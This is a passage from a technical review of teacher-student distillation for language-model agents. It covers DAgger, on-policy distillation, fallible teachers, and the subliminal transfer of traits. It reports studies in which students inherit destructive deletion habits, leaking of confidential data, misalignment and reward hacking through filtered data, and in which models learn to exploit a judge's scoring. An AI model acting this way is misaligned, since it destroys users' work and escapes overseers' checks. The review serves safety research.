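At each turn, the teacher acts with probability $\beta$ and the student with probability $1-\beta$, so the acting model can change many times within a task. The teacher chooses an action at every turn, and the program stores that action as the label even when it carries out the student's action instead.

Li and colleagues ran five rounds, setting $\beta$, the probability that the teacher takes a given turn, to 1 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the rest. Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires the teacher's share of turns to shrink towards zero, but here the student never took more than 40% of the turns on average. At that rate, the student has a $0.4^5$, or about 1%, chance of taking any given five turns in a row, whereas it takes every turn once deployed.

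To illustrate what goes into the dataset, suppose a user reports that a calendar program prints the wrong weekday. The bug is in `dates.py`, but the student edits `display.py`.

| Turn | Who acts | Action carried out | Teacher's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher | Search the code for "weekday" | Search the code for "weekday" |
| 2 | Student | Edit `display.py` | Open `dates.py` |
| 3 | Teacher | Undo the edit | Undo the edit |
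| 4 | Student | Open `dates.py` | Open `dates.py` |

Every row adds one training pair of the history before that turn and the teacher's label. The pair from turn 2 teaches the student to avoid the mistake, and the pair from turn 3 teaches it how to recover. Cloning could teach the student to avoid the mistake but not how to recover from it, because a teacher working alone would never have edited `display.py`. The history for turn 3 includes the student's bad edit, but training does not make that edit more likely, since the loss covers only the label's tokens.

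Each round covers 512 tasks. The program discards rollouts that end without a valid patch, and the student trains for three passes over the remaining pairs. When Li and colleagues introduce the algorithm, they include DAgger's step of pooling data from all rounds. In their experiments, however, they describe updating the student on a fresh batch each round and don't mention reusing old batches.

They also tested a version with a single handover, based on the AggreVaTe algorithm. The student takes up to the first 40 turns, and the teacher finishes the task. The teacher again labels every turn.

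### Scores on software tasks

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. Training used 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug reports, with another 100 held out for testing. The main test was SWE-Bench Verified, a separate set of 500 such tasks, 466 of which would run. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

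| Training method | 4B, SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-Bench | 8B, SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Behaviour cloning | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| DAgger, turn-by-turn mixing | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |
| DAgger, single handover | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |

Turn-by-turn DAgger did best in every comparison, but the margins are small. For the 4B student, it beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points, a difference of 18 tasks out of 466, and sampling error alone is about 2 points on each score. On the held-out SWE-Gym tasks, one point corresponds to a single task.

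The comparison with cloning is also uneven, because the cloned student trained on 684 teacher rollouts that had passed the tests, while DAgger collected up to 2,560 rollouts and kept any with a valid patch. When Li and colleagues matched the amount of training data and tested the 4B student on 100 SWE-Bench tasks, DAgger reached 26% and cloning peaked at 20%. The cloned student also drifted further from the teacher on its own rollouts. Its reverse KL fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to 0.126, while DAgger's stayed near 0.10.

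The teacher wrote most of the turns in DAgger's rollouts, so DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation can't come from showing the student more of its own text. The two methods also use different KL directions, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered. Li and colleagues think the teacher's turns helped because a weak student working alone often gets stuck early, and the teacher then has to correct a rollout that is already failing.

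Research on household tasks suggests that the form of the correction matters too. In *PivotOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld, a text simulation of chores in which a solver can compute the shortest route to the goal from any state. They looked for pivotal mistakes, which are actions that lengthen this route or make the task impossible. In 72 failed rollouts with such a mistake, replaying the task from that point without help succeeded 8% of the time. Replacing the mistake with the solver's action raised this to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying the right action for the next two turns raised it to 58%, so most of these mistakes took little help to repair.

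On-policy distillation barely taught the student to make those repairs. It cut the overall failure rate from 79% to 56%, but the share of tasks that failed after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The median probability of the original mistake dropped from 0.999 to below 0.00001, yet the probability of the right action stayed below 1% at every pivotal turn tested. Reverse KL gives little weight to actions the student almost never takes, whereas a DAgger label directly specifies the right action. The teacher in this test was a copy of the student with extra information, so a stronger teacher might have done better.

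*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares the two approaches using similar amounts of compute, also in ALFWorld. The student acts for a while, the teacher takes over for three turns, and the student trains on those turns along with ordinary demonstrations. This took 0.67 GPU-hours and raised the student's success rate in unfamiliar houses from 71.5% to 77.2%. On-policy distillation reached 72.2% with about the same compute and never exceeded 72.9%, even after 9.9 GPU-hours.

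### Whether compounding error is the main limit

If compounding error is what holds a cloned student back, labels on states the student visits should help more than the same number of labels on states the teacher visits. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested this with a robot that had to retrieve objects from clutter. With 26,373 labels in each case, the robot succeeded 66.7% of the time after training on the teacher's states and 87.8% after training on the student's. Training on 111,555 labels from the teacher's states raised success to only 78.8%. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round, and the next two rounds added about 2 points each.

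*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a limit that DAgger did not remove. Many robots carry out a series of movements before checking their camera again, and they often perform better for it. The usual explanation is that making fewer decisions leaves fewer chances for errors to compound. If so, reducing compounding error should make these long series less useful.

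Zeng and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that screws a leg into a table, using human-gated DAgger. In ordinary DAgger, the expert has to label every state. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) notes that this can tire a human expert and produce poor labels. In the human-gated version, the expert chooses when to take over. Zeng and colleagues started with students trained on 200 demonstrations. In each of three rounds, they recorded failures, hand-marked the points where the expert should have stepped in, and trained on 40 corrections starting from those points.

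The corrections fixed basic errors such as missed insertions, but they hardly changed how long the robot needed to commit to its movements. The expert's use of memory made a much bigger difference. Some demonstrations came from a scripted expert that paused or realigned the leg a set number of times before moving on. The student saw only the last two camera frames, so it could not tell how long it had paused or how often it had realigned the leg. It would line up the leg again and again without inserting it. DAgger did not fix this, because the expert's corrections contained the same pauses, and Zeng and colleagues suggest the corrections may even have reinforced the problem. Giving the student a longer memory helped.

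Compounding error mattered more when Zeng and colleagues cut the training set to 100 demonstrations. So both robotics results can be right, because DAgger helps when the student lacks experience of its own mistakes but does little when the student lacks information the teacher uses.

Language-model agents can usually see the full history, so they are less likely to lose count in this way. But they have other limits that recovery training may not fix. Li and colleagues used another language model to classify the failures of the DAgger-trained 4B student. In about 45% of all tasks, the student submitted a patch that the classifier labeled a wrong solution, rather than an edit to the wrong file or code that would not run. Some of those failures may have started with an early mistake, but others probably occurred because the student could not work out the fix.

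### When the teacher mislabels a state

Suppose the user in the calendar example also has uncommitted changes in the project. At turn 3 the teacher should undo the student's edit. A flawed teacher instead gives the label `git reset --hard`, which returns every tracked file to its last committed version, removing the user's uncommitted work on those files along with the bad edit. The agent then fixes `dates.py` and submits a patch that passes the tests. Li and colleagues' filter would keep this rollout because the patch is valid, and so would a stricter filter that required passing tests.

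How long the bad label lasts depends on whether the developer pools data across rounds. Suppose that, starting in round 2, ten rollouts per round reach this kind of state, and the teacher gives the bad label in all ten that round. The developer repairs the teacher before round 3 but leaves the old data unchanged.

| Round | Bad labels for this state in DAgger's pooled dataset | Bad targets for this state in on-policy distillation |
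|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 0% |
| 11 | 10% | 0% |

A student that fits the pooled labels exactly would still run the destructive command a quarter of the time after round 5, and would not get down to 1% until round 101. On-policy distillation discards its old rollouts, so from round 3 the student learns only from the repaired teacher.

The habit can still remain in the student's weights, since discarding the data does not undo the updates it caused. The repaired teacher can correct the student only when new rollouts reach the same state. Results from He et al. also suggest that on-policy distillation might quickly suppress the destructive command without making the right action likely.

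The pooled dataset does worse if the student learns to stop editing `display.py`. New rollouts then no longer reach the mislabelled state, so no good labels arrive to dilute the bad ones. The bad labels remain all of the data for that state, and every later student trains on them. On-policy distillation gets no corrections there either, but it does not keep training on the bad labels.

If the developer doesn't fix the teacher, DAgger and on-policy distillation both give the student the same bad target each time it returns to a state the teacher gets wrong. DAgger's pooling of labels across rounds does help with occasional random errors, because good labels from other rounds outnumber them. It also lets a developer who finds a bad label delete it and retrain from the original model. On-policy distillation keeps no stored labels, so the developer has to correct the learned behavior with further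 training.

Work on language-model versions of DAgger has barely tested this kind of persistence so far. In Li and colleagues' set-up, a bad label is used for three passes of training, and after that its effect remains only in the weights. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* pools new labels with old demonstrations and retrains from the base model, but for only one round.

A small share of bad training data can noticeably lower a model's score. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, trained software agents on rollouts that a student began and a stronger model finished. In one, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the stronger model took over and fixed it. They trained only on the stronger model's turns, and only on rollouts that passed the tests. Some of these rollouts still contained long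 repetitive loops, such as reading files over and over. Removing the rollouts with loops, which made up 3.6% of the data, raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-Bench Verified from 36.4% to 40.0%. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 13.3% on SWE-Bench Lite, another set of bug-fixing tasks, before this training, and 11% after training on data that included the 8.5% of rollouts with loops.

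A teacher's test score may not predict how good its labels will be. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) compares two vision-language models as teachers in simulated environments. In one maze game, students reached the best possible score with either teacher, although the teachers' own scores were far apart. The method is meant for imperfect but informative teachers, and the paper does not recommend it for teachers that mislead systematically.

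### What cleaned agent trajectories carry

Deleting bad labels works only if the developer can recognise them and no other labels pass on the problem. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested the second condition with offline imitation in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer, which gave it a strong tendency to delete. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. Dang and colleagues discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "purge" or "clean", then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

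The student still picked up the tendency, an example of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data with no visible connection to it. On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, its first substantive action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this rise came from training on short plans, which taught the student to act without investigating. To measure that part, Dang and colleagues trained a control student on plans in the same format from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. The control student's first substantive action was destructive 6.9% of the time.

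In a later test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their commands ran in a simulated environment. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model. When the instructions explicitly forbade destruction, students nearly always complied.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because three training runs gave destructive-first rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% on the ambiguous tasks. Dang and colleagues also could not find what carried the tendency from teacher to student. When a second language model checked the filtered plans, it removed only one of 1,200, and the effect did not shrink. The filter itself may have left a trace in the data, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers'. But the tendency also passed to larger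 students in experiments where the filter kept most of the data.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) found a similar result with longer trajectories and a teacher from another company. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 examples of agents using tools, some with harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. A 70-billion-parameter Llama student trained on them leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of a test scenario, and in 24.6% when the harmful actions were removed from the training data. Training on trajectories that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start still produced a rate of 15.5%, compared with 4.6% for the student without this fine-tuning. A little over half of the increase therefore did not depend on asking Gemini for harmful behaviour. The test used a single prompt, so the rates might be quite different in other scenarios.

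No published study appears to have measured safety traits under DAgger. Li and colleagues report how many tasks their agents solved and how the agents failed, but do not measure harmful or destructive behaviour. The closest comparison is *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which covers cloning, offline distillation and on-policy distillation from a misaligned teacher, but not DAgger.

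There is reason to expect some transfer, because DAgger also trains the student on actions the teacher wrote. It may transfer more of a teacher's bad tendencies than cloning does. Dang and colleagues' teacher wrote plans only for tasks that did not call for deletion. Under DAgger, the same teacher would have to label states where the student has made a mess, and deleting something is often a tempting fix. The data would then contain more destructive labels. A filter could remove the obvious ones, but their results suggest that the remaining labels could still pass on the tendency. A direct test would be to have this teacher label the states a student reaches, filter those labels, train a student on them, and compare it with a cloned student trained on the same number of labels.

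## A fallible teacher correcting the student's mistakes

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher to give good guidance on text it did not write. Mathematics is convenient for testing this because a program can check the answers. Researchers can pick problems the teacher solves by itself, give the teacher a student's flawed partial solution, and see whether it still reaches the right answer.

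### One wrong line

Suppose 17 boxes hold 24 pencils each, 60 of the pencils are broken, and the student must find how many are unbroken. The right answer is 408 − 60 = 348. The student splits the multiplication into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4, and gets the second product wrong. The table treats each number as one token and uses made-up probabilities. As before, the reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.

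| Text so far ends with | Student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 4 = | 58 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| 340 + 58 = | 398 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| 398 − 60 = | 338 | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.17 |
| The answer is | 338 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 |

The teacher penalises the mistake where it happens, but encourages the rest of the wrong solution because each later line follows correctly from the one before. The rewards still add up to about −3.0 because the mistake is obvious. In a harder problem, the teacher might give a less obvious mistake a higher probability. If that probability were 0.25 here, the first reward would be −0.18 and the total about +0.2, so training would on balance favour the wrong solution.

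The teacher might also give some probability to correcting the mistake. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that after a mistake the teacher's probabilities have two peaks, one on continuing and one on a word like "Wait" that starts a correction. Suppose that after "340 + 58 =" the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.09 and the student gives it 0.001, with the rest of each model's probability on 398 and one other number. Forward KL then pushes up the logit of "Wait" with a strength of 0.089, and reverse KL with a strength of only about 0.005.

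Learning to write "Wait" would not teach the student the correction that follows it. The teacher scores only the text the student wrote, so at the next few positions it can suggest "Wait" again but never produces "17 × 4 is 68". A DAgger label covers a whole turn, so it would include the correction.

### How often the teacher follows the mistake

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which introduces the CriticOPD method, measures how well a teacher recovers from a student's mistakes. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student wrote solutions to mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter teacher then completed each solution 16 times from the start and 16 times from each of seven later points.

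For 85 wrong student solutions to problems the teacher could usually solve, the teacher's accuracy fell from 82% at the start to 29% at the last point. The share of its attempts that ended in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. DAgger's better bound requires that the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes with little loss, but here the loss was about 0.53 out of a possible score of 1. For another 65 wrong solutions, to problems the teacher usually failed, its accuracy fell from 14% to 5%.

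The length of the student's text does not explain the drop, because the teacher stayed at 93% or higher throughout solutions that ended correctly. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also found a marked decline along incorrect solutions, and responded by training on only the first part of them. In an earlier test from *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation*, a teacher's advantage over the student in finishing very long solutions shrank from 37 points after 1,000 tokens to 2 points after 16,000. That test did not separate right solutions from wrong ones, so mistakes may account for much of the decline.

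In the CriticOPD experiments, about a third of training tokens came at points from which the teacher would finish correctly less than 20% of the time. The teacher's guidance at these points was weak but still in the right direction on average. At 132 points just after a mistake, a continuation that corrected the mistake received 0.24 more reward per token than one that continued with it. When the teacher could see a written critique of the solution, the difference grew to 1.47.

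The teacher could also recognise mistakes that it went along with. When it was asked to list the errors in a solution without seeing the answer, 73% to 81% of the errors it flagged were real, according to another model that had the answer. This share was about the same where the teacher's continuations were worst. The test did not measure how many errors the teacher missed.

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) found a similar problem within a single turn of an agent's task, using histories that contained uncorrected mistakes. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the share of appropriate actions fell from 80.2% to 56.2% when the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of its command. This is a point in favour of DAgger's whole-turn labels.

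### Training only on what the student gets wrong

If teachers tend to continue the student's mistakes, on-policy distillation should work badly on problems the student usually fails. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correcting or Continuing?* with Qwen3 models of the same two sizes. From 8,000 problems, they picked 1,034 that the student solved at most 75% of the time, and trained it on 904 of them. The KL divergence from the teacher kept falling, but the student did not improve on the AIME 2024 competition. Three runs of one standard recipe changed its score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points.

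The student did have room to improve. In a separate sample of 800 problems, it failed at least once on 116, and showing it a worked solution raised its accuracy on those by 26.9 points.

Yang and colleagues count eight configurations, all of which lowered accuracy, and report a p-value of 0.0078. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest because most of the configurations share the same 30 test problems, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% from one evaluation to the next. Two of the eight also did not use on-policy distillation, since one used reinforcement learning without a teacher and the other imitated written solutions. On AIME 2025, two of the trained students each solved one more problem than the untrained student.

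The same code worked in an easier setting, where a 0.5-billion-parameter student improved from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 grade-school problems. A bug is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. But this student differed in size, model family and starting ability, and the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

Yang and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation works when most of the student's prefixes are correct and can reinforce errors when most are not. They did not measure what the teacher would have written after the mistakes, but the CriticOPD measurements make their explanation plausible. Other CriticOPD results suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Wrong solutions made up 61% of the training tokens in those experiments, yet ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's average on six benchmarks from 34.1% to 50.1%. The CriticOPD student may have had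 more to learn from its teacher, since it started at 12% on AIME 2024, where Yang and colleagues' student already scored at least 40%.

### Which teachers suit which students

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Zuo and colleagues propose two conditions for success. The first is that the teacher and student should reason in similar ways. To measure this, they list each model's most probable next tokens at every position in the student's text and calculate the overlap, the share of tokens that appear on both lists.

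Researchers compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar test scores. One was Qwen's own finished model, and the other was a base model, trained only to predict text, that they had improved with reinforcement learning. The student, also a base model, initially overlapped more with the second teacher and learned more from it. The overlaps later converged, but the difference in accuracy remained.

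The second condition is that the teacher should have learned something the student's training did not cover. A 1.5-billion-parameter student improved little with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same training pipeline. After the teacher had further reinforcement learning, the student improved much more and closed a larger share of the gap between them. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which a larger teacher with a slightly higher score made its student worse.

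Overlap rose during successful training, from about 72% to 91% in one run, but stayed flat in a run that failed. Yet the failing teacher's rewards distinguished right from wrong solutions about as well as the successful teacher's. In a random pair of one right and one wrong solution, the right one had the higher average reward 75% of the time with the failing teacher and 73% with the successful one. Li, Zuo and colleagues suspect that updates from different tokens partly cancelled out in the failed run, but they did not test this.

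Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) provide some support for that idea in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*. When they updated the model on a single token, the token's probability almost always moved in the direction of its reward. In ordinary training, where thousands of tokens change the same weights, a token's probability moved in that direction only about half the time.

High overlap between the student and the teacher can be misleading. In one experiment, the two models used different tokens to mark the end of a response. Training taught the student to stop using its own end marker, but not to use the teacher's, which it almost never sampled. Its responses grew longer and started to repeat themselves. Overlap remained high because the teacher also tends to continue text that is already repetitive by repeating it. The problem went away when both models used the same marker.

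For less obvious mismatches, Zhang and colleagues switch to forward KL wherever the student gives too little probability to the tokens the teacher prefers. This raised average mathematics scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

### Reusing the student's first attempts

Fresh rollouts can hurt the student if training pushes it towards text that the teacher handles badly. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares fresh sampling with semi-on-policy distillation (Semi-OPD), which reuses one stored response per prompt from the initial student, along with the teacher's scores. In Semi-OPD, only the student's probabilities and the resulting rewards change during training. Both methods used the same prompts in the same order, so they differed only in which version of the student wrote the responses.

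Semi-OPD did better for 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs. The table shows five of them, with Semi-OPD's average lead during training in percentage points.

| Student | Teacher | Initial overlap | Semi-OPD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 30B, thinking | 58.9% | +7.6 |
| Qwen3, 14B | Qwen3, 235B, thinking | 63.4% | +5.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 8B | 69.4% | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | Polaris, 7B | 86.8% | −0.7 |
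| Nemotron-Cascade-2, 30B | Its own mathematics expert | 89.3% | +0.1 |

Across all 17 pairs, the lead tended to be larger when overlap was lower, with a correlation of −0.73. The largest lead in the paper is 13.6 points, but part of it may come from a difference in response length, because the fresh-sampling baseline allowed rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens. When both methods were limited to 4,096 tokens, the lead for that pair was 9.5 points at the end of training.

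Zhao, Fu and colleagues think Semi-OPD keeps the student's text closer to what the teacher would write. For poorly matched teacher-student pairs, fresh rollouts grew longer during training, and fewer of their tokens were more probable under the teacher than under the student. Students learned better from complete stored responses than from truncated ones.

Stored text written by the teacher did worse than stored text written by the student in both pairs tested. So at least in those cases, using the student's own text helped, but generating it fresh during training did not. Freshness may matter more for safety training, because stored rollouts cannot contain a bad habit that the student picks up during training, so the teacher cannot correct it.

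Semi-OPD also needs a student whose first attempts are reasonably good. When the student was a base model, fresh sampling worked better. The student's initial ability may also explain conflicting results on whether to train on the teacher's text first. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that doing so helped a base model, while Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that it lowered the final scores of instruction-tuned students.

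### Dropping rollouts that contradict the outcome

None of these methods checks whether the teacher's guidance leads to right answers. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, add such a check. For each rollout $y$ they average the token rewards:

$$G=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_S(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

A positive $G$ means the teacher gives the whole rollout a higher probability than the student does. A program checks the final answer, and training uses the rollout only if $G$ is positive and the answer is correct, or $G$ is negative and the answer is wrong.

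| Final answer | $G$ is positive | $G$ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Keep | Drop |
| Wrong | Drop | Keep |

In the pencil example, the filter would keep the solution with the obvious slip, whose rewards add up to −3.0, and drop the one with the plausible slip, whose rewards add up to +0.2. The filter does not change the token rewards in the rollouts it keeps.

The filter raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.7% to 45.9% for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 44.3% to 49.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On three programming benchmarks, the average rose from 55.0% to 59.0%. Training took about 2% longer, because the method reuses rollouts and teacher probabilities that on-policy distillation already computes.

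The filter dropped 49% of rollouts in the Qwen3 experiments, and surprisingly, most of them had the right answer. The student samples tokens it already favours, so the expected reward at each position is minus the reverse KL, which is never positive. $G$ was therefore negative for 94% of rollouts. Since at most 6% of rollouts could have been wrong answers with a positive $G$, at least 43 of the 49 percentage points must have been right answers that the teacher rated lower than the student did. By the same arithmetic, almost nine-tenths of the remaining rollouts had wrong answers, which is another reason to doubt that training on failures is harmful in itself.

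The dropped rollouts were also useful for training. An 8-billion-parameter student trained only on them reached 43.4%, compared with 44.3% when it trained on all the rollouts and 26.3% before training. Dropping only the right answers with negative $G$ gave 45.3%, and dropping only the wrong answers with positive $G$ gave 45.8%.

The gains may not carry over to other settings. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried the filter on their own models, and it scored below ordinary on-policy distillation in five of six mathematics comparisons. Other methods apply the check differently. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also compares the teacher's preference with a verifier's mark, while *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) tests the teacher on each prompt and switches to reinforcement learning where the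 teacher is unreliable.

### Giving less weight to problems the teacher fails

A teacher that gets a problem wrong may still give good guidance on parts of the student's solution. Ai, Lin and colleagues try to estimate how much of this guidance is worth keeping. Their method works with stored rollouts, where bad guidance could otherwise affect the student repeatedly.

1. The initial student writes a solution to each problem, and the teacher scores its tokens. The teacher also writes its own solution, which a checker marks right or wrong.
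2. A copy of the student trains for 150 updates, using only the problems the teacher got right.
3. For the remaining problems, the method compares the probability of every token in the student's stored solution before and after that training. A token that goes from 0.20 to 0.30 gets a score of $\ln(0.30/0.20)\approx+0.41$.
4. A solution gets a weight of 0.35 if its average score is high and steady, 0.15 if the average is low or the scores vary a lot, and 0.25 otherwise. Solutions to problems the teacher got right keep a weight of 1.
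5. The initial student trains on all the solutions with these weights.

The score measures how much a solution resembles what the student learned where the teacher was right, not whether the solution is correct. Still, some high-scoring examples were complete solutions to problems the teacher had failed.

The method raised a 4-billion-parameter student's scores on all five mathematics and programming benchmarks by 1.6 to 2.7 points compared with the same training without weights. It roughly doubled the compute, from 11 to 22 GPU hours, but still used less than the online methods. Ai and colleagues also tested simpler weights on three mathematics competitions.

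| Weight for problems the teacher got wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 55.0% |
| 0 (leave them out) | 55.5% |
| One reduced weight for all | 56.4% |
| Weight based on the score | 57.1% |

Two-thirds of the improvement came from giving all of these problems less weight. The scores themselves added 0.7 points, a small difference for three short competitions.

### What could replace the answer key

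Both repairs depend on a program that checks whether answers are correct. The filter applies it to the student's answers, and the weighting method to the teacher's. None of these studies tried to correct a teacher's values, which have no answer key, but there are several possible substitutes for one.

A program can directly check for some harmful outcomes, such as an agent deleting a file it should have kept or sending a password to the wrong person. These checks cover only the harms that someone thought of in advance. An agent that does nothing would pass them, so the developer would also have to check that the agent completed the task.

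Most responses would need a judge, such as another language model or a reward model trained on human ratings. Suppose a student writes 100 harmful responses, and the teacher favours 40 of them and disfavours 60. With a perfect judge, the filter would drop the 40 and keep the 60, which teach the student to avoid harm. With a judge that misses a quarter of the harmful responses, regardless of which ones the teacher favours, the filter would keep 10 of the 40 and drop 15 of the 60. If the judge tends to miss the same harmful responses that the teacher favours, the filter could keep far more than 10 of the 40.

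A student can also learn to exploit the preferences of the judge that scores it. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes research in which models trained against one judge, which used a list of written criteria, increasingly got high scores for responses that judges from other model families did not prefer. The paper's method avoids using a judge during training. It shows the criteria to the teacher, which is a copy of the student, and distills the teacher's output into the student.

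People could write the criteria without reference to the teacher, but they would have to settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as when to refuse a borderline request. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead generates criteria by comparing the teacher's responses with the student's. This method assumes that the teacher's responses are good examples, so it could make a teacher's bad values the standard for judging the student.

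Even a good judge would miss dispositions that pass from teacher to student through harmless-looking text. In the experiments on deletion-prone agents, a second language model found almost nothing wrong with the filtered plans that passed on the tendency to delete. The filter would have no basis for treating such plans as harmful, and the weighting method would give them full weight.

Another method, CriticOPD, uses the teacher's own criticism. The teacher lists the errors in a wrong solution, and the student is given the list and rewrites the solution from the last error onwards. The teacher is also given the list when it scores the new text, but the student trains without it. CriticOPD raised average mathematics scores by 4.6 points for one student and 4.1 for another. The method still relied on an answer key to find the wrong solutions and to help the teacher criticise them.

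Without a key, the same approach might help with a teacher that rates harmful responses as bad but tends to continue one that the student has already started (discussed in a later section). It would do little about a teacher that rates harmful responses as acceptable, because that teacher would list no errors.

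## A misaligned teacher and three ways of learning from it

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits even when the teacher writes only harmless material, such as lists of numbers or mathematics, and everything it writes is checked. A developer who distrusts a teacher's values therefore can't rely on these precautions. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

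### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues gave one copy of a model a trait, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. In the best-known case, the prompt told the copy to love owls. This teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a filter removed any answer that was not a plain list of numbers. The researchers used behaviour cloning to train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. When asked about its favourite animal, this student named owls more often than both the original model and a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt.

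Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. A teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and the filter kept only those that were correct and looked harmless. The student trained on them still gave misaligned answers to unrelated open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to hack in an agentic task can also pass to a student, although the result was sensitive to the exact set-up.

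An imperfect filter could explain these results, so Cloud and colleagues looked for leftover traces of the traits. Language-model classifiers did not reliably find any, and neither did reading many examples by hand. Changing the student gave better evidence: numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had some hidden meaning, a different model should have been able to learn from it too. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues concluded that traits pass only when teacher and student share an initialisation, meaning the same starting weights.

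### Why one step of imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this requirement. If teacher and student share their starting weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the core of the argument in a few lines.

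Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. Let $z$ be the outputs the student trains on, and let the matrix $J$ record how much each output changes with each weight at $\theta_0$. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A gradient step that shrinks the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

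$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The inputs affect only $J$, and a squared length is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher. KL losses add a weighting by token probability, which does not change the sign.

Suppose the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step on some loss $L$, so that $\Delta=-\epsilon\nabla L$. By the same algebra, the student's step changes $L$ by about $\nabla L\cdot\delta=-(\eta/\epsilon)\|J\Delta\|^2$, which is zero or negative. The student's loss on the teacher's training objective therefore falls or stays about the same, even though the student doesn't train on that objective.

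A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Both weights start at 0, the model's number output is $2a+b$, and its liking for owls is $b$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $b$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student trains only on the number output, and the gradient raises $a$ twice as fast as $b$. The student matches the teacher's output at $a=0.4$ and $b=0.2$, so it picks up a fifth of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student were instead a different model with number output $2a-b$, it would match the same teacher at $a=0.4$ and $b=-0.2$, and would end up liking owls less than before.

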